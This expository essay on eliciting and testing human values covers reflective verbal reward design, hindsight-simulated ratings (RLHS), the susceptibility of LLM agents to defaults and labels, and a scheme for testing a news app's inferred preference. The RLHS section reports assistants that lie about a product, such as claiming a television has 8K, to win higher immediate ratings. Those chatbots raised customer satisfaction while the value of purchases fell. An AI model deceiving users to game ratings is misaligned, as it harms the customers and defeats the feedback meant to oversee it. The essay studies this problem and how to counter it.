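*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that asks people about their values directly and learns a separate reward function for each person. In the first of two studies, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a simulated farm where four characters each owned an orchard, and one of them moved about collecting apples and rubbish.

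The system first sorts many possible scenes into groups of similar ones and shows the person a typical scene from each group. She says whether the character behaves respectfully, and why. The system then uses a language model to guess which features of the scene she relies on and to suggest others she might consider. For instance, if she judged only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, the system might suggest considering whether it clears up rubbish too. If this changes her mind, she judges the scenes again.

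The system next looks for the scene it finds hardest to classify. If the language model gives "respectful" a probability p₁ and "disrespectful" a probability p₀, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

A scene with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the system asks about the second. The whole conversation then becomes part of the instructions for a language model, which judges new scenes on the person's behalf.

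Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenes. The researchers compared the system with a version that used people's judgements and explanations of the example scenes but left out the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on 30 labels from each person. In the second study, they asked nine people what a driverless car should do when every option would hurt someone.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
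|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same language model, no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures show how often each method matched the person's labels, adjusted in the first study because one label was more common. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The dialogue helped most where people disagreed about the value and had given few examples. Where they agreed more, the networks trained on ordinary labels did better, although they needed 30 labels and the dialogue needed only six. The researchers did not test the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train chat assistants, so the studies do not show that dialogue would beat them.

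The timing is also a problem, because participants labelled the scenes after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed what they meant by "respectful", the labels would reflect that change. A model given the conversation would then have an advantage over one without it, even if the person's original idea was different. Asking some people to label the scenes before the dialogue would show how much of the gain came from this change.

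### Judging an answer after seeing what it led to

Someone who rates an assistant's advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulate what the person would do next and what would happen, then ask for a rating.

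Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that doesn't meet the customer's need as −1 and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

An honest assistant says that none of the televisions will do, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest one says that the cheapest has 8K. If the customer is 90 per cent sure that this is true, the purchase seems to be worth

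0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An immediate rating therefore favours the lie. If the customer rates the advice after learning the television's real resolution, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer 0.

The simulation does not have to be perfect. If it wrongly shows a suitable television 20 per cent of the time, the lie scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, still worse than honesty. A more persuasive lie could make the customer 99 per cent sure and raise the immediate rating to 0.98, but the score would stay at −0.6 because the assistant's sales talk is not an input to the simulator. Exaggerating helps the assistant only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

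Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised simulated customers, using 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When the shopping chatbot learned from immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but the actual value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and actual value rose, and the value ended above zero. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses showed a similar pattern, and in a study with human users, hindsight training improved both satisfaction and actual results. Chatbots trained only on shopping also became more truthful on general tests.

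Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead people only about the consequences that the simulation includes. A customer who learns that her television works, but not that a cheaper one would have done just as well, may be happy with her purchase even though she overpaid. The man whose assistant wrongly accused his sister of theft would need a simulation in which he learns that she took nothing.

The method also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. If an assistant persuaded the customer that resolution does not matter, she might be pleased with the wrong television even in hindsight, as Bob was with conspiracy theories.

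### Who guides the reflection

Whoever sets up the reflection chooses which questions, examples and consequences people see, and each can steer their answers. In the orchard study, five participants reconsidered their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not mentioned. The suggestions may have helped them notice something they had overlooked, but different suggestions might have led them to a different idea. The researchers could have tested this by randomly splitting the group in half and giving each half different suggestions. If the two halves then defined respect differently, the suggestions would have partly shaped their definitions.

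A language model that reflects on a person's behalf may itself be easy to steer. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and can pay to look inside. The models responded more strongly to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information than people who had played the game in an earlier study. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not solve the problem.

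In this game, the default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good choice. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when the game offered them a default, and GPT-4o's rose from 163 to 180. Four models had exactly the same average score as each other with the default, presumably because they accepted it every time. A player who always accepts the default would also accept a badly chosen one.

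Newer models are easy to steer too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to an online grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. Some versions of the shop had one product already selected, and others labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they favoured, so without steering the agents would pick the favoured product half the time.

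| Version of the shop | Picked the favoured product, no reasoning | Picked it, extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

In the standard choice model with β = 1, the default adds about 2.4 to the inferred reward when the agents don't reason and 1.8 when they do. In studies of people, the average default adds about 1.5, though the tasks were different. Reasoning made the agents slightly less likely to accept the default but more likely to follow the label.

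Following the label may be sensible, because the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes and a satisfaction rating is some evidence of quality. Accepting a pre-ticked box is harder to defend. Telling a model to think for longer doesn't guarantee an unbiased judgement. If a pension assistant simulates what an employee would want on reflection, and her file contains the line "currently enrolled", the model may treat her default as her considered opinion. A developer could check for this by changing the line to "not enrolled" and seeing whether the verdict changes.

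### Testing one learned preference

Suppose a news app has inferred from a reader's clicks that she prefers angry political posts to calm reports of the same events. The app could test this inference.

For a month, the app shows her pairs of posts, one of them angry, in random order. She opens the angry one 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 56 per cent when it comes second. The order affects her choice, but she favours the angry post either way. The app then asks which kind she wants more of and, on another day, which she wants less of, so that neither wording determines the result.

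Next, the app tells her that it had been putting angry posts at the top because they attract replies, and shows her how position affected her clicks. It asks whether she wants to change her answer. It also asks her to reconsider a preference it has not steered, such as football over cookery. If she changes both answers equally readily, she may just be responding to being asked again.

The app shows her the consequences of her choices, using her own record where it can. For example, she may have rated her evenings 2 out of 5 after reading angry posts and 4 after calm ones, but also written to her councillor twice after reading angry posts. Somebody has to decide which of these facts to include, so the app should let someone who favours angry posts choose half of them and someone who opposes angry posts choose the other half.

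She can discuss the question for the first time only once, so the app tests the effect of the interviewer on other readers. It randomly assigns 200 readers with similar records to a human interviewer or a language model. If 70 of the 100 who talk to the human keep their preference, but only 45 of the 100 who talk to the model do, the choice of interviewer changes the result for about a quarter of them. Finally, the app stops promoting angry posts for a month, and then a different interviewer asks her the question again without reminding her of her earlier answer.

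| Possible failure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| She opens whichever post comes first | The app has learned about its layout, not about her |
| Her answers conflict with her clicks | At least one is a poor guide, but not which |
| Her two answers conflict with each other | The wording matters, or she has no settled view |
| She changes her mind when she learns about the steering | The preference depended on her not knowing its cause, or she resents the app |
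| She changes her mind when she sees the consequences | She had expected the posts to affect her differently |
| Similar readers' answers depend on the interviewer | The conversation is producing part of the answer |
| She answers differently a month later | The first answer was temporary, or the month without promoted posts changed her |

When a failure has two possible explanations, the app can often test which is right. For instance, if the reader resents the app, she will probably also reject its football suggestions after learning that it promoted football. If the month of calmer posts may have changed her, the app can ask a similar group whose feeds stayed the same.

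Passing is also informative. Suppose the app starts out undecided about whether she would endorse the preference. If 60 per cent of people who would endorse it pass every step, compared with 10 per cent of those who would not, her passing raises the probability that she would endorse it to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent

But nobody knows these pass rates, because measuring them would require another way to tell who endorses what. The steps can also share a flaw, because a reader whose standards come from years in the feed may give the same answer at every step. So the app should also ask people who have never used the feed what they think of her reasons, and let her reply.
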